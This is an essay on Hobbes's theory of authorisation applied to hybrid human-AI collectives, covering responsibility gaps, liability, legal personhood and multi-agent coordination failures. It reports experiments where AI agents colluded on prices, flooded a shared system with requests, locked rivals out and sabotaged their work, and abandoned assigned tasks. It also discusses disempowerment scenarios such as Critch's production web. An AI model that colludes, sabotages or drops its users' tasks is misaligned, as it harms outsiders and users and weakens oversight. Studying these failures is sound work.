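A collective can act only through members or machines that act in its name. When a city hires a caterer, an official signs the contract, but the city owes the money. Hobbes explained how one party's act can count as another's, and his account helps show what changes when an AI system does the acting.

### Authors and actors

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, "Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated", Hobbes traces the word "person" to the Latin for an actor's mask. A natural person speaks and acts for himself, while an artificial person speaks and acts for someone else, as an attorney does for a client. Hobbes calls the one who acts the "actor" and the one who owns the act the "author". In authorisation, the author gives the actor the right to act in the author's name.

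Suppose a merchant sends a buyer to purchase wool. If the buyer agrees to a price, the merchant owes it as if he had made the deal himself. If the buyer orders silk instead, the merchant owes nothing for it, and a seller who never asked what the buyer was allowed to order took that risk. If the buyer only pretended to work for the merchant, the buyer alone must pay.

A crowd becomes one person when every member authorises the same representative. The unity lies in the representative, while the members remain many, and each is an author of what the representative does. The Pomona College seminar handout *Authorization* reproduces the covenant that creates a state, in which each person tells every other, "I authorise and give up my right of governing myself". Members own everything their representative does unless they limit the authority they give, in which case they own only the acts within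 those limits.

Sean Fleming argues in *The two faces of personhood* that Hobbes's state is a person only in the way an estate agent's client is, as a character whom somebody else represents. On that reading, the state needs no beliefs or goals of its own, and a procurement office that met none of the criteria for a group agent could still buy school meals in the city's name.

A representative can also be an assembly, whose majority speaks for all. Hobbes warns that an assembly with an even number of members is often "mute" because its votes cancel out, though a tie can still settle a question. If a court divides equally on whether to condemn a prisoner, the prisoner goes free. The votes of the city's two officials cancel out whenever they disagree, which is an innocent reason to give the AI assessor a vote.

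### Whether an AI can be a representative

Hobbes thinks people can represent almost anything. An overseer can act for a bridge, a master for a hospital, and a guardian for a child or for someone who has lost their reason. None of those represented in these cases can be an author. A bridge cannot authorise anybody, so its overseer's authority comes from whoever owns or governs the bridge. Modern law has similar arrangements. New Zealand treats the Whanganui River as a legal person, and human guardians act for it.

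An AI system could be in the bridge's position, with a person acting for it. In a hybrid collective, the reverse could also happen, with the AI acting for people. *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action* (Sætra, 2021) argues that Hobbes's scheme allows this. A machine can convey words and perform actions, so it can be an actor, although people own what it does. Sætra applies this to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its programmers could not have played its moves, but he thinks they deserve the credit for the win, as a weak man would for lifting a weight in a powered suit he had built.

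Software fits less easily into the law of agency. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a legal agent has to agree to act for the principal and under the principal's control, and software does not agree to anything. According to Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, the law instead treats a program that makes contracts as an extension of its user, who is responsible for its mistakes.

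The two models give different results when an AI exceeds its instructions. Suppose the city lets the assessor spend up to €50,000, but the assessor agrees to pay a supplier €80,000. If the assessor is like a pen, the city owes the full amount. If it is like Hobbes's buyer, the city can disown the deal, and the supplier cannot recover anything from the assessor, which owns nothing. Real agency law also protects outsiders who deal with agents, so a court could choose something in between. I think the pen is the better model here, because the city can limit its own software more easily than a supplier can discover the limits.

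Authorisation is harder to establish for a whole society. Voters authorise a council, the council authorises officials, and the officials use software. In Fleming's *Reply to Critics*, only an *authorised* representative can unite a multitude. An AI that came to run a government through years of good advice might coordinate people very well but still not meet that condition, because officials would have approved each of its proposals without anyone having approved its running the government.

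### One award from proposal to signature

Following a single contract through the procurement office shows how authority and control can separate.

| Step | Who acts | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| The council sets a budget and rules for school meals | Councillors | Everything, including whether to buy |
| The assessor scores forty bids and proposes a winner from a shortlist of three | AI | Which bids people will read |
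| Official B checks the shortlist | A person | The order of the three, or a request to look again |
| Official A signs | A person | Yes or no |
| The caterer starts work | A company | Little, without paying compensation |

Official A exercises the council's authority by signing. But the assessor has already removed 37 of the 40 bids, and no person has read those 37. Official A could legally reopen any of them but would need a reason, and the assessor wrote the reasons in the file.

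Suppose the city now lets the assessor handle small purchases too, and the assessor sends one official 400 proposals a day. In eight hours without a break, the official has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the official can check 48, or 12%. If eight of the 400 contain a serious mistake, and a proper check always finds it, checking 48 at random will catch about one on average.

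The official still has the power to refuse all 400, but most of the control now belongs to whoever decides what the assessor may propose, which proposals it flags and what happens to those that nobody answers. As in Hobbes's tied court, doing nothing still produces a decision. An overworked official who leaves proposals unanswered approves them if the rule is that they go through at midnight, and refuses them if the rule is that they lapse.

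The city could restore some control by capping the number of proposals, but it would lose much of the speed it paid for. It could also have the official write the spending rules and investigate a random sample of purchases in depth instead of approving each one, which would probably give the official more control.

### Why speed pushes people out

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve them, even carelessly. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sandberg predicts that organisations will promise to keep a human in the loop and then find that the human is too slow. In earthquake zones, automatic signals slow trains before the shaking reaches them. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too fast. If interest rates moved strangely at night, a central bank might want software to respond first and wake the head of the bank afterwards.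 In drone warfare, the software finds an angle and repeatedly requests the pilot's permission to shoot.

Speed is a better argument for letting machines stop things than for letting them start things. A trading circuit breaker gives people time to think, and a mistaken halt mainly delays some trades, but nobody can take back a drone's shot. People also set the circuit breaker's threshold in advance, when there is no hurry, so they still control the rule even though they can't decide each case.

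Stopping is not always safe, however. A driverless car that braked whenever it was unsure could cause a collision. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that driverless cars must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents, without time to consult a person. They accept that such cars need considerable autonomy, which reduces human oversight.

Competition can push people out of decisions even when there is time for them to decide. A pilot who takes a minute to consider each drone's request for approval is safer in one sense, but loses to an enemy whose drones act without approval. A rule that keeps people in control may therefore survive only if each side can check that the other follows it.

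### Too little blame to go round

Suppose the assessor reads a caterer's expired hygiene certificate as valid, the caterer wins the school-meals contract, and sixty children fall ill. Official B checked prices and references, as the city's procedure required, but not certificates. Official A relied on B. The software company had warned that the assessor misreads one document in a thousand. The council bought it anyway because the officials had misread one in two hundred.

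Each of these people has something to regret, but none did enough wrong to deserve blame for sixty sick children. Blaming the assessor would achieve nothing if it cannot understand what it did or answer for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the problem in 2004 for learning machines, whose behavior their makers cannot predict. In a hybrid collective, dividing the work among many people widens the gap.

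Sætra thinks the responsibility gap is an illusion. He imagines a man who connects a gun to a program that randomly picks 0 or 1 every minute. The man points the gun at the street, and it fires whenever the program picks 1. When it kills a passer-by, he says he didn't know when it would fire. Nobody would accept this excuse, because he chose to switch the machine on. Sætra adds that if unpredictability did excuse people, companies would have a reason to build systems that nobody can understand, or to claim that they had built such systems.

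The gun example shows that someone who knows harm will probably come isn't excused by not knowing when. The council's position is different because it replaced a worse method with one that made a fifth as many errors, and a careful buyer might make the same choice again even after the poisoning. But Sætra is mainly concerned with accountability, and his argument works there because the city can owe the families compensation for a risk it chose to take, even if nobody deserves condemnation.

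The families may still not get what they want. The philosopher John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but there is no suitable person to punish. Sætra replies with Hobbes's view that punishment exists to correct behaviour, never to satisfy a desire for revenge. He also notes that the problem is old, since companies go bankrupt while the people the public blames go unpunished.

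Herman Veluwenkamp and Frank Hindriks would drop the term "responsibility gap". In an abstract on PhilArchive, they call the concept incoherent and propose to look for "control gaps", where an agent has less control over events than it morally ought to have. This idea fits the case of the official with 400 proposals a day. Asking why the city gave one person a job that nobody could do is more useful than asking whether the official is to blame for the seven missed mistakes.

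### Holding the group responsible

Philip Pettit argues for holding the group itself responsible. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), he says an agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions: it faces significant choices, it can recognise the relative value of its options, and it can choose based on those values. He argues that businesses, universities and churches routinely meet all three. They can also be responsible when their members are not, because the members may have excuses that the organisation lacks.

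In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. The company was prosecuted for manslaughter, but the case failed because English law then required a senior individual to be personally guilty as well. On Pettit's view, the company could have been guilty even without such a person, because it could have organised its work so that somebody made sure the doors were shut.

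The procurement office is in a similar position. B can say that the procedure did not mention certificates, and A can say that checking was B's job. The office cannot use either excuse, because it could have changed the procedure. Pettit's *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* bases its argument on corporations being agents that others can reason with. The families could ask the office why it never checked certificates, and expect its answer to bind it in future.

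This works only if the office is enough of an agent to have a policy. If its awards depend on who is on duty, the families would do better to hold the city responsible. Punishing a public body is awkward, because the sick children's parents help pay its fines. A court order to change the procedure might do more good. Holding the group responsible doesn't have to excuse its members. If B had seen the expired date and said nothing, B would deserve blame too.

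### Making the deployer pay

A legislature can provide for compensation before anyone settles these questions, by making whoever deploys an AI system liable for the harm it does, even if the deployer was not at fault. Chesterman recommends strict duties of oversight, records that let investigators trace what a program did, and financial security against possible harm. He would also let the law give some systems "agency status", so that they could act for people but never in their own name.

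List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if some person or organisation has agreed to take on the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, thinks that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check quality. He also thinks that agreements to transfer liability work only by applying rules about group responsibility that are already justified independently, so AI needs no special rules.

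A rule of deployer liability is easy to apply to the poisoned children's case. The city pays, and can then try to recover some of the money from the caterer and the software company. The rule is less clear when there are many deployers. If the caterer's bidding agent had exploited a known weakness in the assessor, two organisations' systems would have produced the contract award together, and a court would have to divide the liability between them.

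### Creating new legal persons

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in law. Chesterman separates two reasons for creating one. The instrumental reason is convenience, such as letting a company own a factory and be sued in its own name. The inherent reason is that something deserves recognition for its own sake, as human beings do. He concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

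In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman objects that such a person may own nothing. If a driverless car were liable for its accidents, its maker could tell the victims to sue the car. Requiring the car to hold assets or insurance would partly answer this objection, but the law can require the maker to carry insurance without creating a new legal person.

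He also rejects the comparison with corporations, which are groups of people whose decisions can be traced back to human beings. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes firms where tracing decisions this way is becoming difficult. A founder has a team of AI agents research a market, build a prototype and write forecasts for investors, all without supervision. One agent may copy data unlawfully, and another may mislead the investors. Kolt argues that such agents, whatever their legal status, are subjects of law in practice because their conduct either complies with the law or violates it.

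Kolt considers punishing AI agents by disabling them, confiscating their assets or altering them, but finds three obstacles. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them money, highly capable agents may be impossible to switch off, and the threat of punishment may not deter an agent whose motives differ from a person's. These obstacles are reasons to keep a human or an ordinary company liable for as long as possible.

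AI agents also use the law and help to write it. They cannot sue in court, but Kolt mentions online platforms through which they can already hire people to act for them. In Hobbes's terms, such a person is an actor whose employer cannot be an author. If the agent's owner authorised the hiring, the owner answers for the result. Otherwise, the person hired may be the only one answerable. In 2023, a Brazilian city passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had drafted. The councillors were still its authors in Hobbes's sense, because they had the authority to pass it and did.

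A company might even run with no human members. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern, whose book *Autonomous Organizations* (2021) Kolt cites, argues that American law on limited liability companies already makes this possible. A founder would create the company, write an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. Courts or legislatures could close this route, and banks could refuse to deal with such a company. Software can already trade, negotiate and hire, so day-to-day operation would not be the obstacle.

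Hobbes would have seen a different obstacle, which is that a memberless company is an actor with no author. If it holds €50,000 and causes €2 million of damage, its victims lose €1.95 million, and there is no owner a court could pursue. An ordinary company with limited liability can also leave its debts unpaid, but courts sometimes make its owners pay if they used it to commit fraud. I see little reason for a legislature to permit memberless companies unless it requires them to carry insurance in proportion to the harm they might do.

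### Whether a collective could feel anything

Something can be an agent without mattering morally for its own sake. A shipping firm can pursue profit, keep its promises and deserve blame for an oil spill without feeling anything. If it feels nothing, closing it down may hurt its staff and customers but does not hurt the firm. List separates responsibility from a stronger moral status. He thinks some AI systems and companies might bear responsibility without being conscious, and that consciousness might make a case for the stronger status.

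*If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2015) challenges the common assumption that groups are not conscious. Materialists hold that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised. Most would accept that an alien with a very different body could also be conscious if it behaved intelligently and its information processing was complex enough. Schwitzgebel imagines one species whose brain is spread over detachable limbs that communicate by light, and another whose heads contain millions of insects instead of neurons. If these aliens are conscious, a mind does not need a compact body, and its parts can be animals.

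He then argues that the United States has the features that materialists look for. Its people exchange huge amounts of information, and the country as a whole monitors itself, responds to threats and opportunities, and represents its own condition in speeches and statistics. Someone who would call the aliens conscious needs a reason to treat the country differently, and its odd shape is not a good reason. The conclusion depends on materialism being true, so a reader can also take the argument as a reason to doubt materialism.

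One reply is that a conscious thing cannot have other conscious things as parts. Hilary Putnam proposed a rule of this kind in the 1960s. Ned Block answered with a story in which a traveller's body slowly replaces its atoms with particles that are tiny spaceships, each with a conscious crew. The traveller talks and acts as before, and it would be strange if the crews had ended his experience. François Kammerer has since defended a more refined version of the rule against Schwitzgebel.

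List gives a different reply in *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2018), where he tentatively concludes that groups lack consciousness, though they can still be agents. He draws on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a causal whole that is more than the parts separately. People in a firm exchange very little information compared with what passes between the parts of each person's brain.

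AI affects these replies in opposite ways. The rule against conscious parts would exclude a government made of people, but not one made of unconscious software, so a cyborg Leviathan would become a better candidate for consciousness as people left it. But replacing people with ordinary digital computers would not make the collective conscious according to integrated information theory, whose supporters generally hold that such machines integrate very little information in the relevant sense, however cleverly they behave. List's objection could therefore still apply, even though faster and denser connections between members might seem to weaken it.

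None of these arguments gives much reason for concern about the procurement office. Its two officials and assessor exchange a few scores and comments a day, far less than Schwitzgebel's argument requires. If the assessor turned out to be conscious, the city might owe it something, but the city could still close the office without wronging the office itself.

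## Coordination failure among well-behaved members

A hybrid collective can do harm even if every person in it acts reasonably and every AI system does what its user wants. One way is through coordination failure, where the members end up with a worse outcome than they could have reached by choosing jointly. For example, when each driver at a busy junction edges forward to avoid losing a place, the cars block one another and everybody gets home later than if they had taken turns.

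*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of AI agents fail, and the same division works for groups that include people. In miscoordination, the members share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, their goals differ, and they reach a result that could have been better for at least one member without being worse for any other. In collusion, they cooperate where others need them to compete.

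| Form | What the members want | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same result | All the members | Two drivers swerve towards the same side |
| Conflict | Partly different results | Often all the members | Fishing crews empty a shared lake |
| Collusion | More profit each | Outsiders | Rival sellers keep their prices high |

Collusion is a coordination failure only for a group that includes the outsiders. Caterers who keep the price of school meals high have coordinated well among themselves. But the caterers and the city, considered as one group, do badly because the high price prevents some sales that would have benefited both sides.

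### Members who want the same thing

Agents that share a goal can still fail if they pursue it in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American rules require, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian conventions. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31, even though each drove well by the standards of its own country. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, except where a decision takes a split second or communication would take too many resources.

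Newer models can still fail to pool what they know, even when they can talk freely. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with its Claude models. In one, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse candidate, but other facts, each known to only one agent, were enough to make the other candidate the right choice. An agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running other models in only 17% to 36%. Human groups fail in the same way, because discussion drifts towards what everyone already knows.

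Anthropic also asked up to 80 agents to build a computer game together in 12 hours. Agents running two older models proposed about 900 or more changes per run, but most conflicted with one another and never made it into the game. Agents running two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only one model's agents both shared files and got their changes accepted. Identical agents also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In an early run, 18 of 30 agents gave their copy of the project the same name.

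A little disorder can help a group coordinate when every member acts sensibly. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) reports an experiment with 4,000 people in 230 online networks of 20 players. Each player chose one of three colours and saw only the colours of direct neighbours. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour, and everyone earned more the sooner this happened. Players usually picked the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours. This could leave the group stuck with a clash that nobody could remove alone, although a solution existed. To reach it, somebody had to temporarily choose a colour that clashed with more neighbours.

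In most sessions, three simple programs took the place of people. They also picked the colour with the fewest clashes, but some chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. When programs that chose at random 10% of the time held the best-connected positions, 17 of 20 groups finished within five minutes, compared with 20 of 30 all-human groups, and the median time fell from 232 to 103 seconds. Programs that never chose at random made the people around them more rigid, and those that did so 30% of the time unsettled the whole network. The benefit remained in another experiment in which 340 people knew they were playing with programs.

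Only one of the nine combinations of randomness and position clearly beat the all-human groups. The 10% figure is therefore less reliable than the general lesson that a member who always does the locally correct thing can keep a group from a solution that everyone wants.

### Ten firms that could drop human review

When members' interests differ, a group can fail even if every member fully understands the situation. Suppose ten firms employ people to review their AI systems' decisions. A firm that drops the review saves €3 million a year, but its unchecked errors make customers distrust the whole industry, which costs each of the ten firms €0.5 million. If *k* firms drop the review, each of them gains 3 − 0.5*k* million euros, and each of the others loses 0.5*k* million.

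| Other firms that drop review | Result for a firm that keeps it | Result for a firm that drops it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 9 | −4.5 | −2 |

A firm that drops the review gains 3 but causes a loss of 5, shared equally among the ten firms, so it is better off by 2.5 whatever the others do. If all ten drop it, each loses 2. Early results are misleading because the first firm to drop the review gains 2.5, so a trial at one firm would look like a success. Even when five firms have dropped it, each of those five is still 0.5 ahead.

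Suppose each firm asks an AI adviser what to do. A faithful adviser may warn that all ten firms will lose if they all drop the review, but it will still recommend dropping it, because a firm that kept its review while the others dropped theirs would lose 4.5 instead of 2. Better advisers would only bring the firms to this result sooner. In Sandberg's terms, the advisers have first-order alignment because they do what their users want, but lack second-order alignment because they fit badly with the industry around them.

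A good adviser might recommend dropping the review now and also campaigning for a rule that prevents anyone from dropping it. Several kinds of rule would work.

A binding agreement needs a penalty, because a firm that breaks a promise still gains 2.5. The penalty must exceed 2.5 if inspectors catch every breach, and 10 if they catch one in four. The agreement also needs enough members. With seven signatories and three outsiders, each signatory loses 1.5, while each outsider gains 1.5. If one of the seven left, the remaining six would lose 2 each, as much as they would without an agreement. An eighth firm would exchange a gain of 1.5 for a loss of 1 by joining, so a voluntary agreement can stop well short of full membership.

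A tax needs only the legislature's consent. Each firm that drops the review costs the other nine firms 4.5 in total, so a tax of 4.5 makes it bear that harm. An ordinary firm would then lose 2 by dropping the review and would keep it. An unusual firm that saved 6 could pay the tax and still come out 1 ahead, which is the right result, since its saving exceeds the total harm of 5. However, the government has to estimate the harm, and firms may move to a country that doesn't tax it.

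Advisers could negotiate an agreement that commits each firm to keep the review as long as all the others do. If one firm then dropped it, the other nine would drop it too, and that firm would end up with −2 instead of +2.5. If the others took a year to notice, the firm would gain 2.5 in that year and lose 2 each year after, so it would have lost money overall by the end of the third year. This works only if the advisers can verify what other firms are doing and have the authority to commit their own.

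If all ten firms use the same model, they might find it easier to cooperate. An adviser could reason that the other nine will decide as it does, so either all ten firms will keep the review or all ten will drop it. Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists endorse this reasoning. But when Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which cut their rewards.

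### AI agents with a shared resource

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether AI agents can share a resource without destroying it. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the fishing version of GovSim. The agents all decide at the same time how much to catch, discuss the results freely and then fish again. A run lasts 12 simulated months, or less if the fish stock collapses.

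Agents that share a resource can each get more from it by taking less at a time. Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, they can continue indefinitely, and each catches 120 tonnes in a year. If each takes 12, the stock recovers to only 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second. The agents catch the last of the fish in the third month, when each has caught a total of 32 tonnes.

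Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in scenarios involving fishing, grazing and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models sustained the shared resource in only 54% of cases, according to Hammond and colleagues. Those models are long out of date, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, which newer models might overcome.

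But better reasoning has not reliably brought cooperation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes a 2025 experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could pay to punish members who contributed nothing. Models built for reasoning declined to pay more often and contributed less themselves. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites work in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by coordinating. A stronger reasoner can foresee the collapse of a shared fish stock more clearly, but it can also see that others may catch the fish it leaves.

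Several successors to GovSim therefore change the group's institutions as well as its members. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives agents unequal power, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds elected leaders, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines whether agents can change their own rules. The political economist Elinor Ostrom likewise studied the institutions of human communities, many of which have managed fisheries and pastures for generations under rules they made themselves.

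When Anthropic gave agents a computer system with limited capacity but no such rules or other means to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests.

All these groups consisted only of AI agents. The evidence on mixed groups is older but more hopeful. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) describes an experiment in which 1,024 people in 64 networks played a game where contributing helps others but leaves the contributor worse off. Cooperation in such games usually declines. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, it rose from 60.4% to 79.4%, although each bot had information only about its own part of the network. People have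 more reason to be generous to a good partner when they can leave a selfish one. The ten firms could not use this remedy as easily, because a firm cannot choose which competitors share its industry's reputation.

Machine assistance can also change how people cooperate in ways that a performance test misses. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Shirado and colleagues had pairs of people remotely drive robotic vehicles with varying amounts of automatic braking and steering. The researchers tracked how drivers gave way to each other over successive rounds, including after the assistance was switched off, and found effects on reciprocity that they would have missed by measuring only driving performance.

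### Coordination at outsiders' expense

In 2017, petrol stations in Germany began to adopt programs that adjust prices automatically. According to a study by Assad and colleagues, summarised by Hammond and colleagues, adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with some competition. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, a 28% rise is 2.8 cents, which is hard for a driver to notice but adds up across a country. Stations chose when to adopt the programs, so other changes may explain part of the rise. Still, collusion is plausible, because a program can learn from experience that rivals respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices.

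In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, the researchers controlled the whole market, so they could rule out many other explanations. Three to eight agents sold the same product, bought it at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Economic theory predicts that such sellers will undercut one another until almost no profit remains. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One had pointed out in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

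Nobody had asked these agents to collude, and their owners might have been pleased with the profits. *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* (Tangermann) reports a similar result from a simulation of Claude running a vending machine. That cartel is less surprising because the instruction was to maximise profits "at all costs".

The law has more trouble with tacit collusion, in which sellers never communicate, than with explicit collusion, in which they sign a pact. Hammond and colleagues warn that existing law may not cover some forms of collusion between AI systems. It is also hard to say that a simple pricing program *intended* anything. Regulators can still change the market. For example, Hammond and colleagues cite a finding that larger minimum steps between prices can obstruct collusion.

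Such collusion could harm the city's procurement office without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose five caterers could each supply school meals for €100,000, but their bidding agents all learn to ask for about €115,000. If the office's assessor judges each price by comparing it with the others, it will score all five as fair. The similar bids look like healthy competition to the officials, and the city overpays by about €15,000. An independent cost estimate would expose the problem better than a closer comparison of the bids.

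### A network that optimises for something nobody chose

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sandberg describes "my favorite disaster scenario", in which every AI serves its user faithfully and life at first improves. Then the world keeps getting stranger. The price of nickel climbs until AI companies mine the asteroid belt for more of it, and nobody can really explain why. The economy ends up optimising for something that no person chose and no AI values. People may want to stop it, but they have to organise against the system from inside it.

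A collective can fail because of how its members affect one another, even if no superintelligence has seized power and no one has programmed a machine with a foolish goal. In a harmless example from 2011, two simple programs on Amazon responded to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook for about $24 million. Suppose one program always sets its price 27% above its rival's, and the other always sets its price slightly below the first's. Each rule may make sense for its owner, but together they raise both prices by more than a quarter in every round. Starting from $50, the prices would pass $20 million in about 55 rounds.

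Sandberg's argument can be set out as follows:

1. Each AI system does what its own user wants.
2. What happens to everyone depends on how the systems' actions combine, and no user or system controls the combination.
3. Feedback between the systems strengthens some results whether or not anybody wants them.
4. People who ignore their system's advice fall behind, so few can afford to opt out.
5. No law, agreement or other institution corrects the result in time.
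6. So the network can move steadily towards a result that nobody chose, even though every part of it is aligned.

The ten firms reach a bad result even though their advisers are faithful, so a society is not necessarily safe just because each of its AI systems is. But the firms settle on one bad result, whereas Sandberg's economy keeps moving in one direction, as the textbook prices did. The feedback premise accounts for this movement. The premise about institutions is the most doubtful, since somebody did eventually notice that a textbook was priced at $24 million.

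In one experiment, Anthropic tested what happens when faithful agents get incompatible instructions. The researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled, while 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

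These agents resorted to sabotage, so they were more obedient than well-behaved. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents reached a truce by holding a contest to find the fastest version, and the losers abandoned the task their users had set. These truces were possible only because some agents became less faithful to their instructions. A user who wants an assistant that fits well into society may have to accept one that sometimes concedes on the user's behalf.

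Gus Docker, who conducted the interview, objected that people in 1800 or 1900 would also have thought that today's world had gone badly wrong. Sandberg agreed that people can absorb more change than they expect, but said that earlier changes happened for human reasons. Someone from before the Industrial Revolution might find equality between men and women immoral, yet we could explain the long debate that led to it. A change that came only from programs reacting to one another would have no such debate behind it.

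This answer works better for changes in values than for changes in the economy. Traffic jams and a warming climate resulted from millions of separate choices, much like Sandberg's price of nickel, rather than from argument. A better reply might be that the economy could not run without people, so they could notice such trends and slow them down, though sometimes only after decades. That protection weakens if people lose their influence step by step, which Docker calls "a kind of gradual disempowerment".

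### The production web

Before the current wave of AI agents, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) told a related story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the story, software can do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Their last human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

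Goods become cheap and plentiful, so few people complain. The companies deal with one another too fast for human regulators to follow. By the time everyone agrees that the web is not serving humanity, it is too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs for anyone to stop. The world runs short of farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, which people need to survive but the machines don't.

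Critch then changes the details of the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves instead of losing their business to digital currencies. The ending stays the same, because competition rewards whoever automates the next step. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to continue whichever participants carry out its parts. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even though different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will hurry to catch up.

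If Critch is right, shutting down or aligning a single company may achieve little, because another will take its place. He recommends working on both the participants and the process. Developers could give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside, while governments and industries could reduce the pressure to compete and find more cooperative ways to work together.

Sandberg assumes that every part is aligned. In Critch's production web, each company's real objective is opaque and results from training for business success, so the companies may have been misaligned from the start. Critch's story is therefore weaker evidence that aligned parts can form a misaligned whole, but it better explains why the whole would be hard to stop.

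The ten firms suggest how a properly aligned company could contribute to the outcome Critch describes. It could automate, join the web and be as efficient as its rivals while using its wealth as its shareholders wished, and they presumably want breathable air. But it could pass on every euro of profit and still take part in damage that costs them more, because its restraint alone would not prevent the damage. Shareholders who saw this coming could spend their profits on campaigning for limits, or buy the worst polluters and close them. Critch's outcome therefore also requires these efforts to fail.

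Markets also have safeguards, including competition law, safety regulators and courts, but Critch gives specific reasons why they might not work. The main test under American competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and here they get cheap goods. Countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their own rules or lose influence. A government that tried to shut the web down would have to fight the people who depend on it as well as the companies. Each of these failures is plausible, but the catastrophe requires all of them, in every powerful country, and Critch gives no probabilities. He also notes that competition between countries or industries has sometimes raised standards.

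Anthropic also worries that existing safeguards were designed for people. A dishonest trader risks a lawsuit and a bad reputation among colleagues, whereas an AI agent has no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to, and no one who remembers its past dealings. But the company that deploys an agent usually has a reputation and can be sued, so hybrid collectives with identifiable owners keep more of the old safeguards than anonymous agents would.

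### Whether better AI would bargain its way out

The most optimistic objection is that AI will make bargaining so easy that coordination failures disappear. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could settle harms such as pollution by private agreement if bargaining cost nothing. Ten advisers could take only minutes to negotiate a deal to keep human review. Hammond and colleagues agree that AI might consider more possible compromises than people can, monitor agreements and mediate.

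Private information can still prevent a deal. Suppose nine of the firms have agreed to keep the review and offer to pay the tenth to keep it as well. They would pay up to 4.5 in total, and an ordinary firm would accept anything above 2.5. But the tenth firm gains by pretending it needs more, so the others have reason to doubt what it tells them. If they offer 3 to a firm that needs 3.5, the deal fails, although a payment of 4 would have left everyone better off. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved more generally that when buyers and sellers have private valuations, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade. Hammond and colleagues point out that such failures come from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so smarter negotiators may not solve them.

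AI agents might be able to get around the problem in ways that people can't. An agent could let another inspect its code, or reveal what a deal is worth to its user only if the other side is bound not to exploit the information. Most research on these methods is still theoretical. The experiments give some reason for optimism, since Mythos 5 did best both at pooling facts and at ending conflicts. But Anthropic concludes that neither intelligence nor alignment automatically leads to coordination, and its more capable models often locked their rivals out before making peace.

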